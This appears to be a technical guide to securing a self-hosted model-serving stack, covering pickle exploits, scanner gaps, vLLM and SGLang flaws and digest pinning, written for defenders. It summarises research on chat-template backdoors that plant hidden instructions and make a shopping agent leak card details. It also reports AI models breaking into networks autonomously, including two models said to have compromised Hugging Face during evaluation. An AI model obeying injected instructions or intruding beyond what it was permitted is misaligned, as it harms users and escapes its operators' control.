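# Securing the model-serving stack: verifying models, packages and containers, and isolating inference servers

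## What a model-serving stack contains and how it is attacked

A model-serving stack is the set of machines, programs and files that answer requests to an AI model. Commercial providers handle the stack for their customers, but a company that runs a model on its own machines, whether to keep its data in-house or to save money, has to assemble the stack itself. It writes very little of what goes into it. Another developer trained the model, an open-source project wrote the program that runs it, and that program depends on hundreds of smaller packages whose maintainers the company has never met. Anyone who can tamper with one of these parts, or reach the finished system over a network, may be able to take over the system.

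For example, a team might serve a model with 70 billion weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's answers. The developer has released the weights openly, and the team downloads them from a public hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish models. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes about 140 GB. The team runs it on two machines, each with two 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs). The inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests, is vLLM, which is open source and widely used.

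One machine could hold the weights with 20 GB to spare, but conversations in progress also need memory. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B uses about a third of a megabyte for each token (a word or piece of a word). A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 2.6 GB, and seven of them would nearly fill the spare 20 GB. Using both machines puts 35 GB of weights on each GPU and leaves 45 GB free on each. A gateway in front of the two machines authenticates callers and routes their requests.

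### The path of a request

A request starts in a client, such as a chat window on an employee's laptop, and travels over an encrypted connection to the gateway. The gateway decrypts it, looks up the caller's API key (a secret string that identifies an account), checks that the account is within its quota and passes the request on. Many gateways also write each request to a log. A gateway that can send some requests to commercial models also holds the company's keys for those services.

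vLLM receives the request in a web-facing process. That process first applies the chat template, a short program supplied with the model that lays out the conversation as a single text, with markers to show whose turn it is. A tokenizer, also supplied with the model, turns the text into a list of integers. Where the request includes a link to an image, the server may fetch the image, so a caller can cause it to open connections of its own.

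A scheduler then groups the request with other waiting requests and sends the batch to worker processes, one for each GPU. In the example, the first machine's GPUs hold the first half of the model's layers and the second machine's GPUs hold the rest. The workers on the first machine compute their half and send the intermediate results over the network to the workers on the second, which finish the calculation and produce a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 passes through the model. The web-facing process converts the tokens back into text and streams it through the gateway to the client.

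Encryption protects the prompt only as far as the gateway unless the team also encrypts the connection behind it, and even then the inference server has to decrypt the prompt to process it. The worker processes constantly exchange data over internal channels whose designers prioritized speed and usually assumed a private network. Many of these channels do not authenticate the sender.

### The files that had to arrive first

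Before the first request, the team has to install a driver, a container image, the packages inside that image and the model.

The GPU driver is installed on the host, the physical machine's own operating system. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls all memory and devices. A flaw or malicious change there affects everything on the machine.

vLLM itself comes as a container image, a packaged file system with a program and its dependencies. The host starts the program from that image as an isolated process, the container, which sees its own files and its own list of processes but shares the host's kernel and relies on the host's driver. A container is in that respect weaker than a virtual machine, which runs a separate kernel behind a boundary that the processor enforces. The team pulls the image from a registry, a download server for images.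 Whoever built the image probably started from somebody else's, commonly a Linux distribution with the GPU maker's libraries, and added layers on top.

The image contains the packages, which are mostly Python with some compiled code. vLLM directly requires a few dozen, including the machine-learning library PyTorch, and those require others, which brings the total into the hundreds. A package's code has the same rights as the program that imports it, so a small date-parsing library that somebody has tampered with can read the same keys and prompts as vLLM.

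The model usually arrives last, when the container first starts. The model artefact is a folder containing about thirty large files of weights, a configuration file, the tokenizer, the chat template and sometimes Python code that the developer wrote for an unusual architecture. It contains programs, though people tend to think of it as data. The weights are only numbers, but the template and any accompanying code are programs, and some file formats for weights can also cause programs to run.

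### Digests, signatures and pinning

The team needs a way to tell whether the 140 GB on its disk are what it meant to install. The basic tool is a digest, a fixed-length value that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, the most common such function, gives 64 hexadecimal digits whatever the file's size. The digest of a file containing only the five letters "hello" begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, it begins 185f8db3. If a team records the first digest on Monday and gets the second on Friday, it knows that the file has changed. If the digests match, it can treat the file as unchanged, because nobody has publicly shown a way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given file.

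An intruder who takes over the download page can replace "hello" with "Hello", compute the new digest, and post 185f8db3… next to the download link. Computing the digest takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret. A newcomer who downloads the file and checks it against the page will find that the digests match. This proves that the file corresponds to the posted digest, but not who put them there.

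A signature links a file to a person or organisation. The developer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes the signature from the private key and the file's digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. For a whole folder, the developer can list the digest of every file in a manifest and sign the manifest. An intruder who controls only the download page cannot produce the developer's signature for "Hello". However, the check depends on where the team gets the public key, since the intruder could post a false one on the same page. A file with a valid signature can also be harmful, because developers sign files with flaws in them, and an attacker inside the developer's build system may get a poisoned file signed.

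Pinning means specifying the exact version to use. A team that pulls the image labelled "latest" from a registry gets whatever the publisher, or someone with the publisher's password, put there most recently. A version number is better, but some registries let publishers reassign it to different contents. The strictest pin uses a digest, which is computed from the contents and therefore can't be reassigned. Until somebody changes the pin, a pinned deployment receives neither poisoned updates nor security fixes.

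### Two routes of attack

An attacker can get into the stack through what the team installs or through what outsiders can reach.

In an attack through installation, the attacker alters a package, image or model upstream before the server starts and waits for the team to fetch it, as happened with the package for LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The classic danger with model files is deserialisation, the step that turns stored bytes back into program objects. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for this, can make the program reading it call arbitrary functions. Opening a malicious file can therefore give the attacker remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

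An attack over the network needs no tampering. Even if the team runs exactly the release it intended and every digest matches, that release may contain a bug that a specially crafted request can trigger. Known bugs of this kind get a public identifier called a CVE, such as CVE-2026-15969, and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. A server's settings can also expose it to attack, even when the code has no bug. Ollama, another inference server, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, points out that changing a single setting opens it to the internet. The study counted about 175,000 hosts exposed in this way.

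The distinction matters because a defence against one route can be useless against the other. A firewall that blocks every unauthorised connection does not stop a poisoned package, because the team installs the package itself. Checking signatures does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine code.

An attack can also combine these routes. On 30 July 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published six in SGLang, an inference server similar to vLLM. Most of them required no login. One is in a function that replaces the model while the server is running. The function can load weights from a public hub, and the loading code falls back on unsafe pickle reading, so a network request can install a file that nobody on the team chose. Another flaw, in the handling of image links, lets a caller use an ordinary chat request to make the server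 read local files or contact internal services. A gateway that checks only API keys would forward such a request from any valid account. CERT/CC had no patch to offer, and its attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed, so it advised users to keep the server off untrusted networks and disable functions they did not need.

After a break-in by either route, the attacker's code typically runs inside the container with the server's permissions. The damage it can do depends on which files and keys the container holds, which other machines the container can contact, and whether the team restricts its egress (traffic to the outside world).

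### What an intruder gains

Computing time is the simplest thing for an attacker to steal. SentinelLABS describes exposed Ollama hosts as free capacity for spam, phishing and disinformation, with the owner paying for electricity and hardware. To steal it, an attacker may not need to run code on the machine, because an open interface that answers prompts is enough.

Credentials can be worth much more than the GPUs. The stack holds keys to the hub, to cloud storage and often to commercial models. The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) relays a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which an attacker got past the login of an agent application, obtained an API key and used $600,000 worth of tokens in three weeks. One of the SGLang flaws also exposes credentials, because in a particular configuration the server returns its API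 keys to a caller who requests routine status information.

Prompts pass through the gateway and the server in readable form, and logs may keep them for months. Employees paste contracts, source code and medical details into chat windows, so a company's collected prompts can be more sensitive than any single database it owns.

The team in the example loses nothing if someone steals the weights of a public model it serves unchanged. Theft does become a loss once the team has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further, on private data. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer 140 GB of weights in about 19 minutes. According to CERT/CC, an SGLang server with no API keys configured lets a remote attacker start a transfer of all its weights, using a mechanism meant for moving them between machines.

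Control of the model's answers is the hardest kind of attack to notice, because the service keeps running. An intruder who can edit the chat template, the weights or the gateway's code can add a hidden instruction to every conversation or alter replies on a chosen subject. If employees use the model to write software, the altered replies end up in the company's code. If the model can call tools, for instance to read files or query databases, the intruder can also use it to act on other systems.

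### AI-assisted intrusion in late 2026

All of these weaknesses existed before attackers had capable AI models, but attackers can now find them more quickly and cheaply. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports a marked rise since September in attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs built for authorised security testing in which an AI model carries out the steps of an intrusion. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Attackers pair them with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers. Stolen keys and unguarded inference servers could well supply those resellers.

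The NCSC says AI now finds weaknesses in minutes that might have gone unnoticed for years, such as "a forgotten key or an unprotected API". A carelessly installed inference server fits that description. Martin reports that, according to the agency, the frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet service provider. The attack reached subscriber records and planted web shells, small scripts for running commands remotely, on three servers within 13 minutes. A team that checks its alerts once a day would have learned of the attack long after it happened.

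The NCSC's November statement concerns known weaknesses, while a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is relevant to unknown ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's account. The institute then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as an enterprise network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

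The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, so the result does not directly measure how a vLLM deployment would fare, but it weakens the old assumption that an attacker needs rare skill and many days to find a path nobody planned. The NCSC's response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), similarly describes a changed "risk calculus for all organisations", and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit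 their risk assessments.

Safeguards on the public versions of the Astra models keep most criminals from using this ability. How long that lasts depends on how soon open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without such safeguards, catch up. Earlier in 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that size, an open-weight model would match the Astra result in the first half of 2027 or soon after.

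## What can run when a model is loaded

Each time the example server starts, it reads the model folder from disk, and some of what it reads can run as code before the first request arrives. How much can run depends on the file format of the weights, the program that opens them, and any template or Python code that comes with them.

### Pickle, a format that calls functions

PyTorch, the library on which vLLM is built, made pickle its standard format for models in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding an object. They run on a small virtual machine inside Python. Most opcodes only put a number or a piece of text on the stack, where the machine keeps its working values, but one kind imports a function or class by name, and another calls it.

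Suppose a file stores the date 5 December 2026. In simplified form, the machine imports Python's date class and puts it on the stack. It puts the numbers 2026, 12 and 5 on top and bundles them into a list of arguments. The call opcode takes the list and the class off the stack, calls the class with the three numbers, and leaves the resulting date in their place. A stop opcode ends the run, and Python returns whatever is on top of the stack. Model weights load in the same way, except that the file names a PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor (a block of numbers).

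A pickle file specifies which functions Python calls to rebuild an object. This lets the format store almost any Python object, including objects from libraries written after the format was designed, but it also lets a file run an attacker's code. The file can name a function that executes operating-system commands, and pickle will import and call it just as it would a harmless class such as date. The call happens during loading, before the server has an object to inspect. The rest of the file can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

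Security researchers have warned since 2011 that loading a pickle file can run code. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report that others have found malicious models on Hugging Face with code that profiles the machine, steals credentials or opens a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can type commands. They also found that in March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained at least one pickle model. Those repositories accounted for about 2.1 billion downloads a month.

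That number overstates the danger, since 1.7 billion of the downloads went to repositories that also offered the safer safetensors format. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickle. Large language models are less exposed than most, and Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in safetensors. However, people who fine-tune and republish them sometimes add a pickle file that records the training settings, which isn't needed to serve the model.

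### Limiting what pickle may call

One way to make pickle safer is to restrict what it can import. PyTorch's weights-only loader permits a short list of functions, mostly ones that rebuild tensors, and stops with an error when a file names anything else. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

Some good models fail this test. Kellas and colleagues examined the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and could trace the function calls in 1,426 of them. In 219 of those (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader forbids. People had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. All the refusals were caused by 36 functions, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy.

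Library maintainers get complaints when models stop loading, and some respond by switching off PyTorch's restriction. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its own loading code, so anyone who loads a model through Flair loses PyTorch's protection without changing any setting.

The loader itself can also have bugs. *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw that could let a crafted file corrupt memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists its publication date as 27 January 2026. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

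PickleBall, the system that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single list with one for each library. A legitimate file has to call only the functions that rebuild the kind of object the library expects, and the library's source code shows which those are. An analyser works them out in advance:

1. It puts the library's model class in a queue.
2. It takes the next class from the queue and checks whether the class specifies its own function for rebuilding objects.
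3. If so, it adds that function to two lists, one of things a file may import and one of things a file may call. The types of the function's arguments join the queue.
4. If not, it adds the class to the import list only. The subclasses and the types of the class's attributes join the queue.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

A modified version of pickle then checks every import and call against the two lists. The analyser inevitably misses some functions, because a Python program can attach new kinds of data to an object while it runs. So when a file imports something unlisted, the loader inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if a program later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded this way, because the unlisted parts were leftover training records.

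Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%) with the same output as under ordinary pickle. The weights-only loader also blocked all 84 but loaded only 157 benign models (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to prepare the lists for a library, and loading a model took a median of 1.75% longer.

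The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of libraries. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, where the weights-only loader accepted none, but only 15 of 51 for YOLOv11, an image-recognition library whose models refer to the same class by different names. Its perfect score against malicious files calls for some caution because earlier scanners had already identified 82 of the 84. An attacker who knows the lists might do better. Depending on the library, the benign models called 2 to 11 different functions, while the lists permitted 61 to 64. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that someone might combine permitted functions into an attack, though they know of no case. They also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analyser could read it, so PickleBall is still more a research tool than a product.

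### Formats that hold only data

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor, and the rest is raw numbers. The format has no opcode for importing or calling anything, so an attacker has no built-in feature to abuse, though the program that reads the file could still contain a memory bug. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

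A safetensors file cannot restore a model by itself, because the weights are useless without code that defines how the layers fit together. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that storing only weights shifts trust to whoever supplies that code. For a common model such as Llama, vLLM already contains the code, and the team has to trust vLLM anyway. For an unusual model, the code may come from the same stranger as the weights.

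GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is the usual format for quantised models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. A single GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer, the model's dimensions and the chat template. The weights are plain data, as in safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in the format. However, the chat template is a program, and people who download a single large binary file are unlikely to look for a program inside it.

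### Why Keras's "safe mode" was not safe

Some formats are designed to restore a complete model, including its structure, without pickle's dangers. Digregorio and colleagues examined two that are advertised as secure. Keras, a deep-learning library, saves a model as an archive that describes the layers in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Its safe mode, on by default, blocks layers that contain arbitrary Python code. Skops, a format for the library scikit-learn, also uses JSON. It lists any unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only after the user approves them.

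The researchers found three previously unknown flaws in each, and all six allowed a file to run code while loading. Keras converted names in the JSON file into Python functions with too little checking, so a file could name a function unrelated to Keras. Version 3.9 restricted imports mainly to Keras's own modules, but some of those contained functions that an attacker could misuse, including one that turned off safe mode, so the maintainers had to add further restrictions. Keras also accepted the safe-mode setting for its older file format but ignored it without warning until version 3.11.3.

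In two of the Skops flaws, the part of the file that the user approved did not determine which function the loader used. In the other, a tool for writing model documentation fell back on a pickle-based loader when a file was not in the expected format. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

JSON text cannot run, but a loader that turns names in the text into function calls does the same thing as pickle's import and call opcodes, so security depends entirely on the loader's checks. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, at first declined to fix the problem with the older format. It told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, writing that "Models are code". The Keras maintainers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

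Users trusted Keras's "safe mode" label more than its record justified. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them the study was about security. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with Keras loading code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when safe mode was on, and the number who worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. With PyTorch's weights-only setting, comfort rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although that setting permits far less. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the two Keras answers is large enough to take seriously.

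### What scanners catch

Hubs also try to find malicious models before anyone downloads them. Most scanners disassemble a pickle file without running it and compare the functions it names with a list of dangerous ones. Liu and colleagues explain that such a list is never complete because, although Python has only a few basic functions for running code, ordinary libraries contain many others that call them indirectly. A list of permitted functions causes constant false alarms, because every library needs different ones. Hugging Face's pickle scanner combines the two lists and leaves the user to judge any function that appears on neither. The best scanner that Liu and colleagues tested failed to detect 89% of the indirect functions they had collected.

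Kellas and colleagues ran two scanners on the same 336 files as the restricted loaders:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Benign models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Reads the file and looks for forbidden functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | Permits one fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
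| PickleBall | Permits a list made for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed attacks, and the loaders rejected harmless models. On a server that holds credentials, rejecting a harmless model does less damage than loading a malicious one.

In *ShadowPickle*, a larger test published in July 2026, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun made 3,000 malicious models using three classes of attack and ran five open-source tools on them. The tools missed the malicious model in 48.5% of the 15,000 scans. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the models. Fickling detected all of them but also flagged 94% of 3,000 benign models, which makes its warnings nearly useless. ModelTracer, which had missed almost half the malicious models in the earlier test, detected 89% in this one with no false alarms. A scanner's detection rate evidently depends so much on which attacks are tested that no single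 figure is a good guide.

Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded samples to four hubs. Four of the five scanners on Hugging Face found nothing, and the fifth flagged two of the three classes. OpenCSG's scanner never examined the files, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

The fifth open-source tool, the weights-only loader, refused 68% of the malicious models, including all 2,000 in two of the three attack classes. The 961 it missed all belonged to the third class, which works only if the victim has first installed a tampered Python package. An attacker who has persuaded the victim to do that can already run code on the machine. The benign models were popular text-generation models, and the loader refused only 1.8% of them. The 15.4% that Kellas and colleagues measured across all kinds of pickle-only repositories is therefore probably too pessimistic for a team that serves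 language models.

A clean scan can also mean that no scanner could analyse the file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attacks to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, but it labelled a harmless Keras model with a custom layer "Unsafe". In the survey, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans uploads.

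### Python code in the model folder

A model with a new architecture can include its own code, even if its weights are in safetensors. The developer puts Python files in the repository and adds a configuration entry that names the class to load. Hugging Face's software then downloads the files and imports them.

The `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether the server can run code from a model's repository. When it is on, whoever controls the repository can run code on the server, now and after any later update. When it is off, the software should refuse to import the repository's code files. This protection works only if every part of the program that might load those files checks the setting first. In the first half of 2026, the vLLM project disclosed three flaws in its checks on code specified by a model.

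NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) describes a vulnerability in vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0. While identifying the model's type, vLLM imported the classes named in the configuration without checking `trust_remote_code`, the setting that controls whether code supplied with a model may run. The attacker's code ran at startup, so the attacker needed only influence over the repository or folder that the server loaded, not access to the server's API.

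In CVE-2026-4944, programmers had written the value "true" directly into the code for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, this overrode the user's explicit refusal, and the flaw scores 8.8 out of 10. The security company Rapid7 calls it an incomplete fix for CVE-2026-22807 and a similar 2025 flaw, since the files for these two families load code by a separate path. The flaw is also recorded in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, whose *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) lists every version from 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 as affected. A team that upgraded to 0.14.0 in January to fix the earlier flaw was therefore still exposed if it served a model from either family.

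CVE-2026-41523, published in June, was caused by a check in vLLM that Python could skip. vLLM lets a model specify its activation function, a simple formula applied between layers, and it checked the choice with Python's `assert` statement. Programmers use `assert` to catch their own mistakes during development, and Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so servers running in that mode did not check the model's choice. According to NVD, anyone could then run code on the server by publishing a malicious model, and 0.22.0 is the first fixed version.

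vLLM supports a great many model families, and each brings loading code in which a programmer can forget the check. It is safer to give the setting nothing to act on. If the model folder contains no Python files and the server cannot download any, a forgotten check has no outside code to import. Red Hat's advice goes in the same direction: load only trusted models and cut the server off from untrusted repositories.

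### Chat templates

The server runs the chat template on every request. The template is usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions, loops and text operations. An attacker can use a hostile template against either the server or the model.

A template can be used to attack the server if it can reach Python itself. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that prevents this, but SGLang did not use it in its reranking function, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. A model file with a malicious template could run code on the server as soon as a request reached that function. Switching to the sandboxed mode fixes the flaw. CERT/CC published it as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026, three months before the six SGLang flaws described earlier. A week after publishing it, CERT/CC had received no reply or patch from the maintainers. The Python version of llama.cpp had a similar flaw in 2024,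 which its maintainers fixed.

Sandboxing does not stop a chat template from attacking the model, because the template only has to add text. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates in GGUF files without changing the weights. When a user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original.

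The tests covered 18 models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or the altered template and with or without the phrase. With the original template and no phrase, the models were right about 90% of the time. The altered template alone and the phrase alone each changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but together they reduced it to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son to go into medicine, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

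The researchers then repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The attack's success rate differed from the llama.cpp result by less than 5% on average. Every server runs the template before the model receives any input, so similar results are expected, and changing servers would not help the example team.

The effects were worse when the model could take actions. In a test with a web-shopping agent, the altered template took effect at the checkout form. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Defences that filter web pages or messages for hidden instructions did not help on a standard agent benchmark, because this instruction was part of the system prompt. On that benchmark, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two of the models, but in only 19%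 with Qwen3-8B. It often failed with Qwen3-8B because the model ran out of room for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, and no scanner flagged them. Attackers have ample opportunity to do the same. In April 2026, about 180,000 repositories on the site contained GGUF files, making up 89.5% of its quantised models. Volunteers make most of the quantised copies because the original developers often publish only full-precision weights. But the GGUF files contained only 3,130 different templates in total, which suggests that most files reuse a familiar template and that an unfamiliar one deserves attention.

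The straightforward defence is to extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues doubt that this would work across a whole hub, because many organisations change templates for good reasons and would set off false alarms. Attackers can also evade automatic searches for suspicious patterns by disguising the code. A team that serves only three or four models can have someone read every difference and reject any that the publisher cannot explain.

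### A loader policy for the example deployment

The team with the 70-billion-weight model could write its policy on half a page:

1. The server loads weights only from safetensors files. The team deletes any pickle files from the model folder and names the format in the server's settings, so that the server cannot fall back on pickle by itself.
2. `trust_remote_code` stays off, the folder contains no Python files, and vLLM is at version 0.22.0 or later.
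3. The chat template comes from the original developer. Someone reads it, stores it with the team's own configuration and points the server to that copy.
4. If a model exists only as pickle, the team converts it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no credentials and no network connection, using the weights-only loader in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later.
5. A scanner's warning blocks a model until someone has investigated it. A clean scan does not count as approval.

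Following these rules for the model in the example takes perhaps an hour. Its weights are available in safetensors and vLLM has its own code for the architecture, so the only work is deleting a few files and reading one template.

If a developer releases a model with a new architecture that vLLM does not yet support, the second rule means the team has to wait for support, or else review the developer's Python code and build it into its own container image. The developer's later updates to the repository then don't change the code the team runs. This work takes a programmer who understands the code, and the team has to repeat it for each new version it wants.

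Quantised models also need more care. A copy at four bits per weight would take about 35 GB instead of 140 GB and fit on a single GPU, which makes it attractive. If it comes as a GGUF file, the first rule excludes it. The team could make an exception, because the weights in a GGUF file are only data, but it should then compare the template in the file with the developer's original. This comparison cannot show whether a volunteer has altered the weights. Making the quantised copy in-house from the developer's weights avoids both problems but takes some computing time.

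The policy causes the most problems with the older, smaller models that often run beside a language model, for instance to transcribe speech or recognise objects in images. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, all 95 benign models that the weights-only loader rejected came from four libraries: flair, YOLOv5, YOLOv11 and PyAnnote, which processes audio. The loader accepted none of the models from these libraries, so the fourth rule would fail for them too. PickleBall would have loaded 46 of the 95. If the team needs such a model, it should run the model in a separate container that holds no keys and can read only the prompts it needs.

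## Pinning and signing model files

The loader policy controls how the server opens a model folder, but it does not verify that the folder contains the model the team chose. To check this, the team needs a reference that always leads to the same files and a trustworthy record of what those files contained.

### Why a model's name is not enough

On Hugging Face, a model's name has the form owner/model and refers to a Git repository, which saves each set of changes as a commit. A program that downloads a model by name gets the newest commit on the main branch. In the example deployment, if the developer uploads new weights between the first machine's download and the second's, the server will run the front half of one version and the back half of another.

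The owner of a name can also change. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. If a developer deletes an account without transferring its models, downloads fail until somebody recreates the name, so users have a chance to notice. If the developer transfers the models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. An attacker who then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as the original breaks the redirect. Programs that use the old name then download the attacker's model, with no outage to alert their users.

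Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each catalogue they found models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When the service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's service this was a dedicated container with limited access, while on Microsoft's they obtained the endpoint's permissions and a foothold in the customer's cloud environment. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

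Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This protects Google's customers but not teams that download directly from Hugging Face. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes a related flaw in the applications that Hugging Face hosts. The site forms an application's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen, so "user/space-name" and "user-space/name" get the same address. If the owner of the first deletes it, an attacker can create the second and take over every web page that still embeds the original.

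An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace the files behind any name on it, even one that has never changed owners. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating them.

### Pinning a commit and recording digests

Git computes an identifier for every commit, normally 40 hexadecimal digits, from the commit's contents and history. Hugging Face's software accepts this identifier in a setting called `revision`, which pins a server to that commit so that it ignores later uploads. If an attacker re-registers the repository's name, the download fails unless the new repository contains the pinned commit. The attacker could include it by copying the old history, but the server would then download the original files.

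The identifier covers the weights indirectly. Git handles large files poorly, so the repository contains a small pointer file with the SHA-256 digest of each one. However, download programs generally request a commit's files from the hub without recomputing the identifier to check them. Most repositories also still compute their identifiers with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same digest.

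A commit pin protects against changes of name and version, but a compromised hub could get around it. The team can therefore compute the SHA-256 digest of every file after the first download and keep the list with its own configuration. Each machine then checks its copy against the list before loading. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend copying the model to storage that the team controls, so that a restart does not depend on the hub. They also suggest searching the team's code for other model names, which can turn up in default settings and comments.

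The recorded digests cannot show that the first download was genuine. The team can compare them with the digests of a copy from another hub or from a colleague who downloaded the model months earlier. This would catch tampering at one of the sources, but not a model that was malicious from the start.

It also matters which program checks the digest. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined this for KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, which is a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes can check a deployment against company policy before accepting it, but KServe has usually not downloaded the model by then. A policy tool could look up the digest behind a name and approve it, but the name could point to something else by the time the download starts. Kliukovkin concludes that the program that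 downloads the model should also check the digest, unless the team packages the model as a container image, for which signing tools already exist. His proposal to add such a check to KServe was still under review in July 2026.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

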